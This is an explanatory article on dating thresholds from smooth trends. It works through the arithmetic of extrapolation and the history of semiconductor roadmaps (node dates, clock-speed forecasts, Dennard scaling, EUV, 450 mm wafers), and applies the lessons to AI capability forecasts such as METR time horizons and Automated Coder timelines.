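# Dating known thresholds from smooth trends: chip roadmaps, carbon budgets, aviation and what they imply for AI

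## What does it mean to date a threshold from a trend?

On several measures, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown fairly smoothly for years. The testing organisation METR (2026) tracks one of these measures, the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every six or seven months over the long run. Many people who worry about AI expect danger to begin at a particular level of ability, for instance when AI systems can build better successors without human help. If they are right and ability keeps growing smoothly, can anyone forecast when AI will reach that level?

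Smooth growth can produce a sharp change. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of nuclear fission. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and runs away if it leads to more than one. Adding uranium a little at a time moves that average smoothly from just below one to just above it. The page's answer for AI is "probably", though it admits that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. Its companion page, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, notes that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about atomic weapons but could not have said that the first test was six years away.

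*Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* observes that AI offers few finished cases to learn from, so people on both sides of the argument borrow from other fields. The sceptical newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed in 2024 to processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds, which climbed for decades and then stopped rising. On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites solar power, which kept growing while forecasters repeatedly expected it to level off, and Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* cites powered flight, which arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo calls the flight example weak evidence.

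### From a line to a date

Trend extrapolation means extending the past path of a measured quantity into the future, usually as a straight line on an ordinary or logarithmic scale. A threshold is a level of that quantity at which something of interest happens, or at which people declare that it has happened. The crossing date is when the extended line reaches the threshold.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origin of Moore's law, Gordon Moore plotted the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, using five points from 1959 to 1964. He extended the line to 1975, when it reached 65,000 components. That was a doubling every year, or ten doublings from about 64. Moore chose a year and read off the number of components, whereas a forecaster dating a threshold chooses the number and reads off the year.

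Moore's line was straight only because of the scale. On an ordinary scale, equal distances up the page stand for equal amounts, and a quantity that keeps doubling sweeps upwards ever more steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore climbs by the same distance every two years, which makes a straight line. In symbols, if the quantity is $x_0$ today and doubles every $T$ years, then after $t$ years

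$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad \log_2 x(t) = \log_2 x_0 + \frac{t}{T}.$$

The crossing date follows from dividing a distance by a speed. For a quantity that grows by a constant amount each year, the wait is the gap to the threshold divided by the yearly growth. For exponential growth the same rule holds in logarithms. With the threshold at $L$,

$$\text{years to crossing} = \frac{\log_2 L - \log_2 x_0}{1/T} = T \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{x_0}\right).$$

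The logarithm here is simply the number of doublings still to go.

Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and the threshold is eight times today's level. Eight is three doublings, so the quantity reaches the threshold in six years. If the doubling time is actually 18 months, it takes 4.5 years, and if it is 30 months, it takes 7.5. If the doubling time is right but the threshold is off by a factor of two, the date is off by one doubling, or two years.

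| Threshold, as a multiple of today's level | Doubling every 18 months | Every 24 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 8 times | 4.5 years | 6 years | 7.5 years |
| 16 times | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |

The further away the threshold is, the more an error in the doubling time shifts the crossing date, whereas misplacing the threshold by a given factor shifts the date by the same amount at any distance. If the threshold is 1,024 times today's level, or ten doublings away, the same uncertainty about the doubling time puts the crossing anywhere from 15 to 25 years away, but a factor of two in the threshold still shifts it by only two years.

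AI forecasts show both effects. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out that if its absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date of a given ability would shift by only about two years. This is consistent with the formula, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 20 to 23 months at six or seven months each. An error in the rate matters more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI systems that can carry out week-long projects arrive by the late 2020s on the longer-run trend, and perhaps as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster recent trend.

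Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used the formula in nearly its simplest form. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and wanted to date what they call an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They measure progress by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the crossing in about May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's fuller model, adds less than four months. Lowering the present uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound,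 adds almost two years, because going from 0.04 to 1 takes about 4.6 doublings. The estimate of today's level can therefore affect the date more than the choice of threshold.

### Three ways to be wrong

A crossing date can fail because the trend bends, because the threshold lies elsewhere, or because the measured quantity is not the one that matters. (Random scatter around a trend adds an error of its own, even when none of these happens.)

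Most critics of extrapolation worry that the trend will bend. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation becomes unreliable once the forces that drove the past trend change substantially. Often the change is an approaching limit, and the trend turns out to be an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then flattens. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential. In the logistic curve, the most common version, the percentage shortfall below a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error can easily hide.

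The effect on the date can be very large. Take the eightfold threshold again, on a logistic curve whose early growth doubles every two years. If the ceiling is 16 times today's level, the curve crosses the threshold in 7.8 years instead of six. If the ceiling is ten times today's level, the crossing takes 10.3 years, and if it is seven times, the curve never reaches the threshold. A trend can also bend without a physical ceiling. According to AI as Normal Technology, processor makers stopped raising clock speeds because they judged further increases too costly and mostly pointless, and nobody could have read that decision from the earlier trendline.

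It is also a mistake to see a bend too early. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed. They offered this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts were, rather than as their own forecast. Astral Codex Ten ranks it first among premature announcements of a flattening, because of the time horizon measured for the next model released.

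Trends can also bend upwards. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, a single parameter, which governs how fast the doublings speed up, can move the date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. By November 2026 the group was dealing with an upward bend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They moved their forecasts earlier in response.

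When the threshold lies elsewhere, the quantity reaches the assumed level on schedule, but the expected event either doesn't happen then or has already happened. If growth is fast, a moderate error in the threshold shifts the date only slightly, as the factor-of-ten example showed. The date can be far off when nobody can place the threshold to within several doublings. Lifland and colleagues turned to coding uplift partly because they could not tell which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. If none does, the formula cannot produce a date, however precisely the slope is known.

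The remaining error is to track the wrong quantity. AI as Normal Technology made this complaint about scaling laws, which relate a language model's size and training to its performance. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model guesses the next word, improves predictably, but users care about what the model can do. METR lists similar gaps for its own measure, the time horizon. A 50% success rate is far too low for work where failures are serious or hard to spot. The test tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. And the time horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. That is five to seven doublings, so if both grew at the same pace, a threshold that depended on visual work would come roughly three to four years after one that depended on programming.

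A forecast can also be too cautious if it measures something other than the goal. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* gives the example of transistor density, which fell behind its old trend while energy use per computation and cost per transistor kept improving. Computer buyers had never wanted density for its own sake, so a forecaster who watched only density would have concluded too soon that progress had ended.

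### Convention, physics and people

How exposed a forecast is to these errors depends a good deal on where its threshold comes from.

Some thresholds are set by convention. The best known is 1.5 °C of global warming above the 1850–1900 level. The MIT Climate Portal's *Why did the IPCC choose 2° C as the goal* traces the older limit of 2 °C to the economist William Nordhaus, who suggested in the 1970s that such warming would take the world beyond anything human civilisation had experienced. Small island states pressed for 1.5 °C at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included both numbers. The portal compares them to a speed limit. Harm increases with each tenth of a degree, and no particular harm begins at 1.5 °C. The climate scientist Piers Forster concludes that the only acceptable limit is the one humanity collectively decides on (Forster, in *1.5°C*), though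 Rogelj (2024) adds that this political target has a scientific basis.

When convention sets a threshold, a forecaster knows its value. The Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C goal, for example, cannot turn out to be 1.9 °C. But the convention may not specify what counts as crossing the threshold. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, notes that the Paris Agreement does not formally define a 1.5 °C world, and that a single year above 1.5 °C would not breach the goal. Two people can therefore agree on every temperature reading and still disagree about the crossing date.

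Other thresholds come from physics. A satellite in a circular orbit 300 km up needs a speed of about 7.8 km/s, as ESA's *Space velocity* explains, and a slower one falls back towards the ground. The required speed is $v = \sqrt{GM/r}$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Earth's mass and $r$ is the distance from the Earth's centre, so engineers could calculate it long before any rocket came near it. No committee can change it, and reaching it makes a physical difference. Some physical thresholds are harder to work out in advance. A chain reaction runs away when the multiplication factor passes one, but physicists had to find out how much uranium that requires.

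The last group of thresholds comes from comparison with people. One example is the point at which a chess program plays better than the world champion. Players and programs can share one rating scale, so the threshold is the champion's rating. That number can change as champions improve or are replaced, but only slowly.

Such a crossing takes time, however. On chess's Elo scale, a player who expects to score 90% against an opponent is rated about 380 points higher. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* repeats figures from Andy Jones of Anthropic: chess engines gained 50 points a year, and a grandmaster who would have won 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. These figures are not quite consistent, since a swing from 90% to 10% takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at that pace. Either the engines improved faster in that decade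 or the percentages are imprecise. In both cases, engines became "better than a grandmaster" over several years, so a forecaster has to specify whether the phrase means the first win, an even score or near-certain victory.

The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies mostly resemble the chess case, but without the rating scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals greater risk and a need for stronger safeguards. Examples included the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company and the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The paper found that only one of the company's thresholds, a dramatic acceleration in AI research, had a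 fairly precise quantitative definition, and it found no indication of how Anthropic would measure that acceleration.

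## How did the chip industry set dates for each new generation?

Chipmakers could measure their thresholds in nanometres (billionths of a metre). From 1992 the industry published tables, called roadmaps, of how fine the lines on a chip should be in each generation over about the next 15 years. The roadmaps grew out of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip keeps doubling at a steady pace.

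### Moore's two forecasts

Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild in 1965, began with the cost per component. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, so each component gets cheaper. But complicated chips are more likely to have defects, and beyond some point the spoiled chips raise the cost per component again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He calculated that, with the tolerances manufacturers already achieved, 500 components could sit along an inch, or 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He thought that getting more working chips out of each batch would take engineering effort but no fundamental research.

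Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, divided the roughly 65,000-fold rise in complexity since 1959 into three causes (Moore 1975, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*). Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", which largely meant using space that earlier designs had needed for isolation and wiring. The densest chip of 1975, a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, had almost no idle space left, so Moore expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the other two trends to slow, and concluded that by the end of the decade the number of components would double about every two years instead of every year.

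The slowdown came at once. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained that he had forecast it for later because he knew Intel was preparing two larger charge-coupled memories, which would have kept the old pace going for a while. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging corrupted stored data, and Intel never sold the memories. Moore also thought he should have trusted his calculation of the slope. A factor of 640 in 16 years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months, which he found fitted the next two decades better than his round figure of two years.

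"Moore's law" has never had a single agreed rate. The industry's roadmap gave the doubling time as 18 months in its 2001 edition and 24 months in its 2005 edition. Moore remarked that by 1995 people applied the name to almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Why suppliers needed a common date

Finer lines come from lithography. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive film. Other instruments then measure the result, a step called metrology. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines, but a machine that uses it also needs a lens, a mask and a resist that work at that wavelength.

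*Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, by the management researchers Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner in Solid State Technology, describes how problems with supporting components can delay a new generation of lithography. When the industry moved to light of 248 nanometres (nm), mercury lamps were too weak, so suppliers had to develop a new laser. The old lens materials absorbed the light, and the masks needed a new material. Resist was perhaps the biggest obstacle, because existing resists could not absorb enough energy to react properly. The 248 nm machines took 12 years from launch to dominate the market, compared with six for the previous generation, which mainly needed a new lens. Sales of the 248 nm machines took off as the number of conference papers on their resists declined, which suggests that resist had been holding them back. X-ray lithography, introduced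 in 1978, never reached mainstream production, largely because it lacked a suitable mask.

Resist makers and machine makers therefore each have to bet on when the other's product will be ready. These bets were also getting more expensive. Moore recalled in 1995 that a piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. According to the 2005 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), suppliers had to deliver trial versions of tools and materials two to three years before the first production. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap for many years, estimated that research needed about ten years in universities and laboratories before manufacturers could take over, as McLellan (2017) reports in *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*. That is roughly why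 the roadmap's tables looked 15 years ahead. McLellan adds that the whole industry has to settle on one solution because so many kinds of company must work with it.

Competitors who jointly plan when to introduce new technology would normally draw antitrust scrutiny. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) points out that a 1980s US law gave registered research consortia limited immunity, and that the roadmaps flourished under it.

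### Who wrote the roadmaps

One such consortium was SEMATECH, which American chipmakers set up in the late 1980s after losing ground to Japan. The Defense Department paid half the cost. Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe the early planning from the inside in *International Technology Roadmaps*. SEMATECH's founders held roadmap workshops in 1987 and 1988, and the lithography group was already considering the mask, resist and metrology that each type of machine would need. In 1991, participants in MicroTech 2000, a workshop held by a federal committee, considered whether the country could reach 120 nm manufacturing by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts. They produced a plan, though many in the industry doubted that the acceleration would be worth the cost.

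The Semiconductor Industry Association took up the work, with Moore in charge. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days and planned five more chip generations, up to 2007. The association revised this national roadmap in 1994, with almost 300 participants, and again in 1997. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the exercise at about $1 million a year.

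By then chipmaking had spread across the world, and in 1998 the Americans invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join them in producing what became the ITRS. Its committees published a full edition every odd-numbered year from 1999 and updated the tables in even-numbered years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* records this schedule up to 2013, and the last edition followed in 2015. The ITRS was succeeded by the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which is part of the IEEE, the professional society of electrical engineers. Gargini moved to the IRDS as its chair.

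Most of the people who set the dates worked in the industry that would have to meet them. Of the 1,288 experts who worked on the 2005 edition, 53% came from chipmakers and 20% from suppliers of equipment and materials. Most of the others came from research institutes, consortia and universities.

### From a shrink factor to a table of dates

The unit of the roadmap was the technology node, a generation in which lengths on the chip shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to about 0.7 times their previous size. Because area is proportional to the square of length, each node halves the area of a component, so twice as many fit in the same space. After two nodes, lengths have halved and four times as many components fit.

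The writers chose one length to stand for all the others, the half-pitch of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The half-pitch is half the distance from one metal line to the same point on the next. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) dates the arrival of a node, or chip generation, to the year when a first company ships more than 10,000 chips a month made with production equipment, provided a second company starts production within three months. The dates therefore mark the leading edge, and most factories followed later.

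The node cycle, the time from one node to the next, was three years from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, and each new generation of memory chip held four times as many bits as the last. Halving the area of each bit only doubles the number that fit on a chip of the same size, so part of the remaining increase had to come from larger chips. Larger chips became uneconomic, and in the late 1990s many companies shortened the cycle to between two and two and a half years so that shrinking could provide more of the increase.

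The half-pitch follows the same exponential formula as before, except that it halves every two node cycles. Starting from $L_0$, with a node cycle of $T$ years, after $t$ years it is

$$L(t) = L_0 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/2T}.$$

A three-year cycle means that lengths shrink by 10.9% a year, and a two-year cycle means 15.9%.

The half-pitch row of the 2001 ITRS follows from this rule. The roadmap starts from 350 nm in 1995, counts three two-year cycles to 2001, and then assumes five three-year cycles.

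| Year of production | Years since previous node | Exact half-pitch (nm) | Published figure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | – | 350 | 350 |
| 1997 | 2 | 247.5 | 250 |
| 1999 | 2 | 175 | 180 |
| 2001 | 2 | 123.7 | 130 |
| 2004 | 3 | 87.5 | 90 |
| 2007 | 3 | 61.9 | 65 |
| 2010 | 3 | 43.8 | 45 |
| 2013 | 3 | 30.9 | 32 |
| 2016 | 3 | 21.9 | 22 |

Each exact figure is the one above it divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so eight shrinks divide the starting length by 16, taking 350 nm to 21.9 nm. Lengths for the years between nodes are calculated from the annual rate. Reducing 90 nm by 10.9% a year for three years gives 80, 71 and 64 nm, close to the roadmap's 80, 70 and 65 nm for 2005 to 2007.

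The arithmetic is simple, and choosing the cycle length takes nearly all the judgement. The last three nodes had each taken two years, but the writers agreed on three for the future, while noting that the faster pace might continue. At two years per node, 22 nm would have been dated 2011 instead of 2016. The 1999 edition had placed 100 nm three years after 130 nm, although a full shrink from 130 nm goes to 92 nm. By the formula, that rounding alone delays the schedule by about nine months. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (ITRS, 2000), an update to the main tables, set out three scenarios for correcting the schedule. All three brought 130 nm forward to 2001 and kept a three-year cycle afterwards, but they differed on the next node, which was 100 nm in 2005, 100 nm in 2004, or 90 nm in 2004, skipping 100 nm.

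Resist makers needed more specific targets than a row of lengths to know what to develop, so specialist working groups supplied them. After a central committee drew up the main table, the groups for lithography, wiring, testing and other areas worked out what their technology would have to achieve each year. They could tie each of their rows to a "driver" row in the main table. If the committee moved the driver forward by a year, the dependent row moved with it by default.

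One chain of requirements began with the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current. In the 2001 table, gate length in microprocessors falls from 65 nm in 2001 to 9 nm in 2016. A shorter gate needs a thinner insulating layer beneath it, but oxide layers less than 2 nm thick leak too much current for many battery-powered devices. The groups concluded that low-power chips might need a new insulating material by around 2005. The groups treated costs the same way. In the 1992 roadmap, the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer falls from $4.00 to $3.50 by 2007, with 35% of the total allotted to lithography.

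### The red brick wall

The roadmap could set a clear requirement for 2016 even if nobody knew how to meet it, and it used colours to show whether a solution was known. In the 2001 edition, a white cell meant that manufacturers had a solution and were already refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of one fit for manufacturing. The 2005 edition added a category for stopgaps, which would let production start on time while engineers worked on something better.

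The industry called the point where red cells filled the table the "red brick wall". The trend would stop there unless somebody made a breakthrough. The 1999 edition put the wall at 100 nm, which it expected in 2005. The 2001 edition said the industry could hit the wall as early as 2003, because the schedule had sped up. Most of the red areas in the 2001 tables began within five years.

The colours added to the trendline an estimate of how much anyone knew about reaching each point on it. However, the 2001 ITRS admits that red covered two very different situations. In some cases, experts expected the industry to reach the value eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed method. In others, they expected that the industry would never reach it, either because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end. The ITRS also complained that people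 treated every number as certain whatever its colour, and by 2005 it was insisting that red figures were warnings and should not be treated as targets.

### A threshold the forecasters chose

The 22 nm threshold comes from counting eight shrinks down from 350 nm and marks no physical change. The roadmap therefore could not be wrong about where the threshold lay, as a forecast of a chain reaction could be. It could still be wrong about the pace, or track a length that no longer represented overall progress. The second problem had arisen by 2005, when the roadmap dropped the term "node" because microprocessors and flash memory were shrinking on separate schedules. Companies kept using node names, though McLellan observes that it is hard to find anything that measures 10 nm in a "10 nm" process.

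The industry also chose the pace. When the Americans revised their roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that the industry could keep quadrupling complexity every three years until 2010. But according to Spencer and Seidel, they couldn't agree on how progress would slow, so the organisers assumed that the pace would continue. The specialist groups tended to set conservative requirements when left to themselves, and the ITRS committee later used its main table to counter this. It based its targets partly on the commercial value of keeping up the historical rate.

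The 2005 ITRS describes the roadmap as less a forecast than a guide to where research should go. It gives 2012 as the year for volume production on 450 mm wafers. That date came from an economic model, and the committee adopted it mainly to make the working groups start on the technical problems. No chipmaker had to meet such dates, but many tried to beat them, and the 2001 ITRS complains that this quickly put parts of the roadmap out of date.

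## Which of the chip roadmap's dates held, and which failed?

Chipmakers met or beat every date the 1994 roadmap gave for the nodes from 350 to 130 nm. The table compares the dates in four roadmap editions with the years when volume production began. The production years down to 130 nm come from the 2003 edition of *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, which asked DRAM manufacturers when they had started making customer-approved chips in quantity.

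| Half-pitch | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | – | – | – | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1998 | – | – | – | 1998 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | – | – | 2000 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 | – | 2002 |
| 65 nm | 2010 (as 70 nm) | 2008 (as 70 nm) | 2007 | – | 2007 |
| 18 nm | – | – | – | 2018 | 2020 (logic chips) |

The 1994 dates, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce, assumed three years per node. The first two nodes arrived on time. After 1998 the cycle shortened to two years, so 180 nm arrived a year early and 130 nm two years early. The National Research Council's *Defining a Decade* (1997) confirms the starting point, reporting that most leading manufacturers were using 350 nm technology in 1995. If anything, the table understates the industry's lead, because the 1994 edition dated the first shipment of a memory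 chip, which comes before volume production.

The roadmap committee noticed the acceleration while it was happening. The 2000 update of *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* reports that the 1998 and 1999 revisions found the node cycle running at least a year ahead of the 1997 edition. The committee believed that 250 nm had arrived in 1997 and 180 nm in 1999, so in the 2001 edition it moved 130 nm forward to 2001, which was slightly too early. Records from the DRAM manufacturers later showed that all three nodes had arrived a year after those dates. The committee was right about the two-year pace, but because it had misdated the earlier nodes, it also misdated the one for the year of publication.

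The evidence for the later nodes is thinner. The 65 nm production date comes from the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007), and is the committee's own entry for that year rather than the result of a factory survey. The 18 nm date is a tougher test because it was forecast 11 years ahead. In the 2007 edition, the half-pitch of the lowest wiring layer on processors falls from 68 nm in 2007 to 18 nm in 2018. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) puts the arrival of 18 nm wiring on logic chips in 2020, so the forecast was two years too early. The 2003 edition was slightly closer. It forecast 21 nm for the same wiring in 2018, which would reach 18 nm in 2019 if it kept shrinking at the forecast pace.

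### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

The same documents also forecast clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Those forecasts failed badly. The 2001 figures below come from slides by Kahng (2002), and the others come from the roadmap tables.

| Edition | Forecast for 2005 (GHz) | For 2007 | For 2010 | For 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.5 | – | – | – |
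| 2001 | 5.2 | 6.7 | – | – |
| 2003 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 53.2 |
| 2007 | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |

IEEE reports that clock frequency stopped at 4 to 6 GHz, so the 2003 edition's forecast for 2018 was about ten times too high. Its forecast for 2007 was off by a factor of two, judging by the figure the committee entered in 2007. For 2005, the oldest forecast was the most accurate. The 1999 edition predicted 3.5 GHz, and Intel's fastest processor that year ran at 3.8 GHz. Both later editions had raised the forecast. The 1999 edition's forecast of 10 GHz for 2011 was also too high.

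The committee did not extrapolate clock speed on its own. It derived the figure from the speed of a transistor. In the 2007 model, one clock cycle lasts as long as 12 inverters, the simplest logic gates, take to switch one after another. If $\tau$ is the delay of one inverter, the frequency is

$$f = \frac{1}{12\,\tau}.$$

The committee expected transistor delay to shrink by 14.7% a year, which raises the switching frequency by 17% a year, and the 2005 edition assumed that processor clock speeds would rise at the same rate. In 2007 the committee kept the 17% for transistors but cut the growth of clock speed to 8%, because faster clocks would have pushed chips beyond about 200 watts. The transistor trend had not changed, but the assumption that clock speeds would follow it had failed.

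The assumption had been reasonable for decades because of Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. A transistor uses energy whenever it switches, and the power this takes is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuit has to move at a given voltage $V$. Suppose engineers divide both the dimensions and the voltage by the same factor $\kappa$. The capacitance also falls by $\kappa$, and the transistor can switch $\kappa$ times as fast, so its power becomes

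$$\frac{C}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{V^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot \kappa f = \frac{P}{\kappa^2}.$$

The transistor's area has also fallen by $\kappa^2$, so each square millimetre of chip gives off the same amount of heat as before. From one node to the next, $\kappa$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so twice as many transistors fit in the same space and they run 41% faster.

All this depends on lowering the voltage. A transistor that works at a lower voltage also has to turn on at a lower voltage, which makes it harder to turn off completely, so it leaks current while idle. The thinner insulation under the gate leaks as well, so engineers had to stop lowering the voltage in step with the dimensions. If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speeds up, the factors of $\kappa$ cancel and each transistor uses as much power as before. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat per square millimetre doubles at every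 node.

Anyone who compared the rows of the 2003 tables could have seen the problem. Between 2003 and 2009, the half-pitch halves from 100 to 50 nm and the clock speed rises about fourfold, but the supply voltage falls only from 1.2 to 1.0 volts, when Dennard scaling required a fall to 0.6. By the formula above, each transistor's power then rises by about 44%. A chip of the same size has four times as many transistors, so its total power rises nearly sixfold. The same edition allowed the maximum power of a high-performance processor to rise by only 41%, from 149 to 210 watts. Even as a rough estimate, a sixfold rise is hard to fit within that limit. The estimate leaves out leakage, which widens the gap, and the fact that much of a processor is memory that seldom switches, which narrows it.

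The forecasts for voltage slipped at the same time. The 2001 edition forecast that high-performance processors would run on half a volt in 2013. The 2003 edition moved that date to after 2018, and the 2007 edition moved it to after 2022. According to IEEE, processors reached a practical limit of about 120 to 130 watts in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers responded by putting several slower processing units, or cores, on each chip. The extra cores helped only with work that programmers could divide among them, and performance no longer doubled every two years.

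### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers kept shrinking the half-pitch without the machines many of them had expected to need. In the late 1990s, lithographers thought 193 nm light would reach its limit near the 100 nm node. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, was one of several candidates to replace it, and the industry group EUV LLC began developing it systematically in 1997. The 1999 roadmap dated the 100 nm node to 2005. EUV machines entered high-volume manufacturing in 2019, 14 years after that date.

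The main obstacle to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was its weak light source. The resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, needs a fixed amount of light energy to react, so a source with a tenth of the power takes ten times as long to expose each wafer. IEEE explains that early EUV sources produced a few watts, but factories needed hundreds to expose wafers fast enough to make money. Sources of more than 100 watts reached pilot production lines only in 2018.

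Meanwhile, chipmakers kept using 193 nm light by exposing the same layer several times. Each pattern fell in the gaps left by the last, so the lines were closer together than a single exposure could draw them. This kept the half-pitch shrinking, but every extra exposure added machine time and cost. When it became too expensive for makers of flash memory, they stacked memory cells instead, and by 2020 they were shipping products with more than 100 layers.

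EUV shows that a node's date can depend only loosely on the date of a supporting technology. A forecaster in 1999 who correctly predicted EUV's 14-year delay might well have wrongly concluded that chip features would stop shrinking at 100 nm.

### Wafers of 450 mm

Chipmakers can also cut costs by using larger wafers. A wafer 450 mm across has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, so each pass through the factory yields more chips. The roadmap's date for the change moved repeatedly:

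- The 1999 edition has 450 mm wafers in 2014.
- The 2003 edition brings them forward to 2011–2012.
- The 2007 edition has factories using either size from 2012 and only 450 mm from 2016.
- Allan (2010), in slides on the 2009 edition, gives 2012 for pilot lines and 2014–2016 for production.

Chipmakers never adopted 450 mm wafers, and the leading factories still use 300 mm wafers. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography machine market, paused its work on 450 mm equipment in late 2013, when its customers were no longer committed to a date.

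The committee had calculated when the industry would need larger wafers to keep the cost per transistor falling at its historical rate of about 29% a year. In 2003 it warned that the change might have to come sooner if other savings fell behind schedule. But calculating when an industry will need something doesn't show that anyone will pay for it. Equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every factory machine for a handful of customers who would then have needed fewer machines. The 2007 ITRS acknowledged that chipmakers and suppliers would have to cooperate to find the money.

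The previous change of wafer size, to 300 mm, had happened on schedule. Spencer and Seidel record that the 1994 roadmap standardised 300 mm wafers for the 180 to 130 nm generations, which it dated to 2001–2004. Factories began building up 300 mm capacity in 2001.

### What "5 nm" means

The half-pitch dates held up well partly because the comparison above does not use manufacturers' product names. From the 1970s until well into the 1990s, the half-pitch and the transistor's gate length were almost equal, so one number indicated both a chip's density and its speed. Then processor makers began shrinking the gate to about 60% of its previous length at each generation, rather than 70%, and the two measurements diverged.

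By 2003, companies were announcing "90 nm" chips whose finest wiring had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm. When asked, manufacturers told the ITRS committee that the name was an average of the half-pitch and the printed gate length. The committee's own figures for that year, a 120 nm half-pitch and a 65 nm gate length, average about 92 nm. The committee responded by labelling its own nodes "hp90", "hp65" and so on, to show that it meant the half-pitch. According to IEEE, some companies later used the gate length alone, and eventually each new name was simply 70% of the one before.

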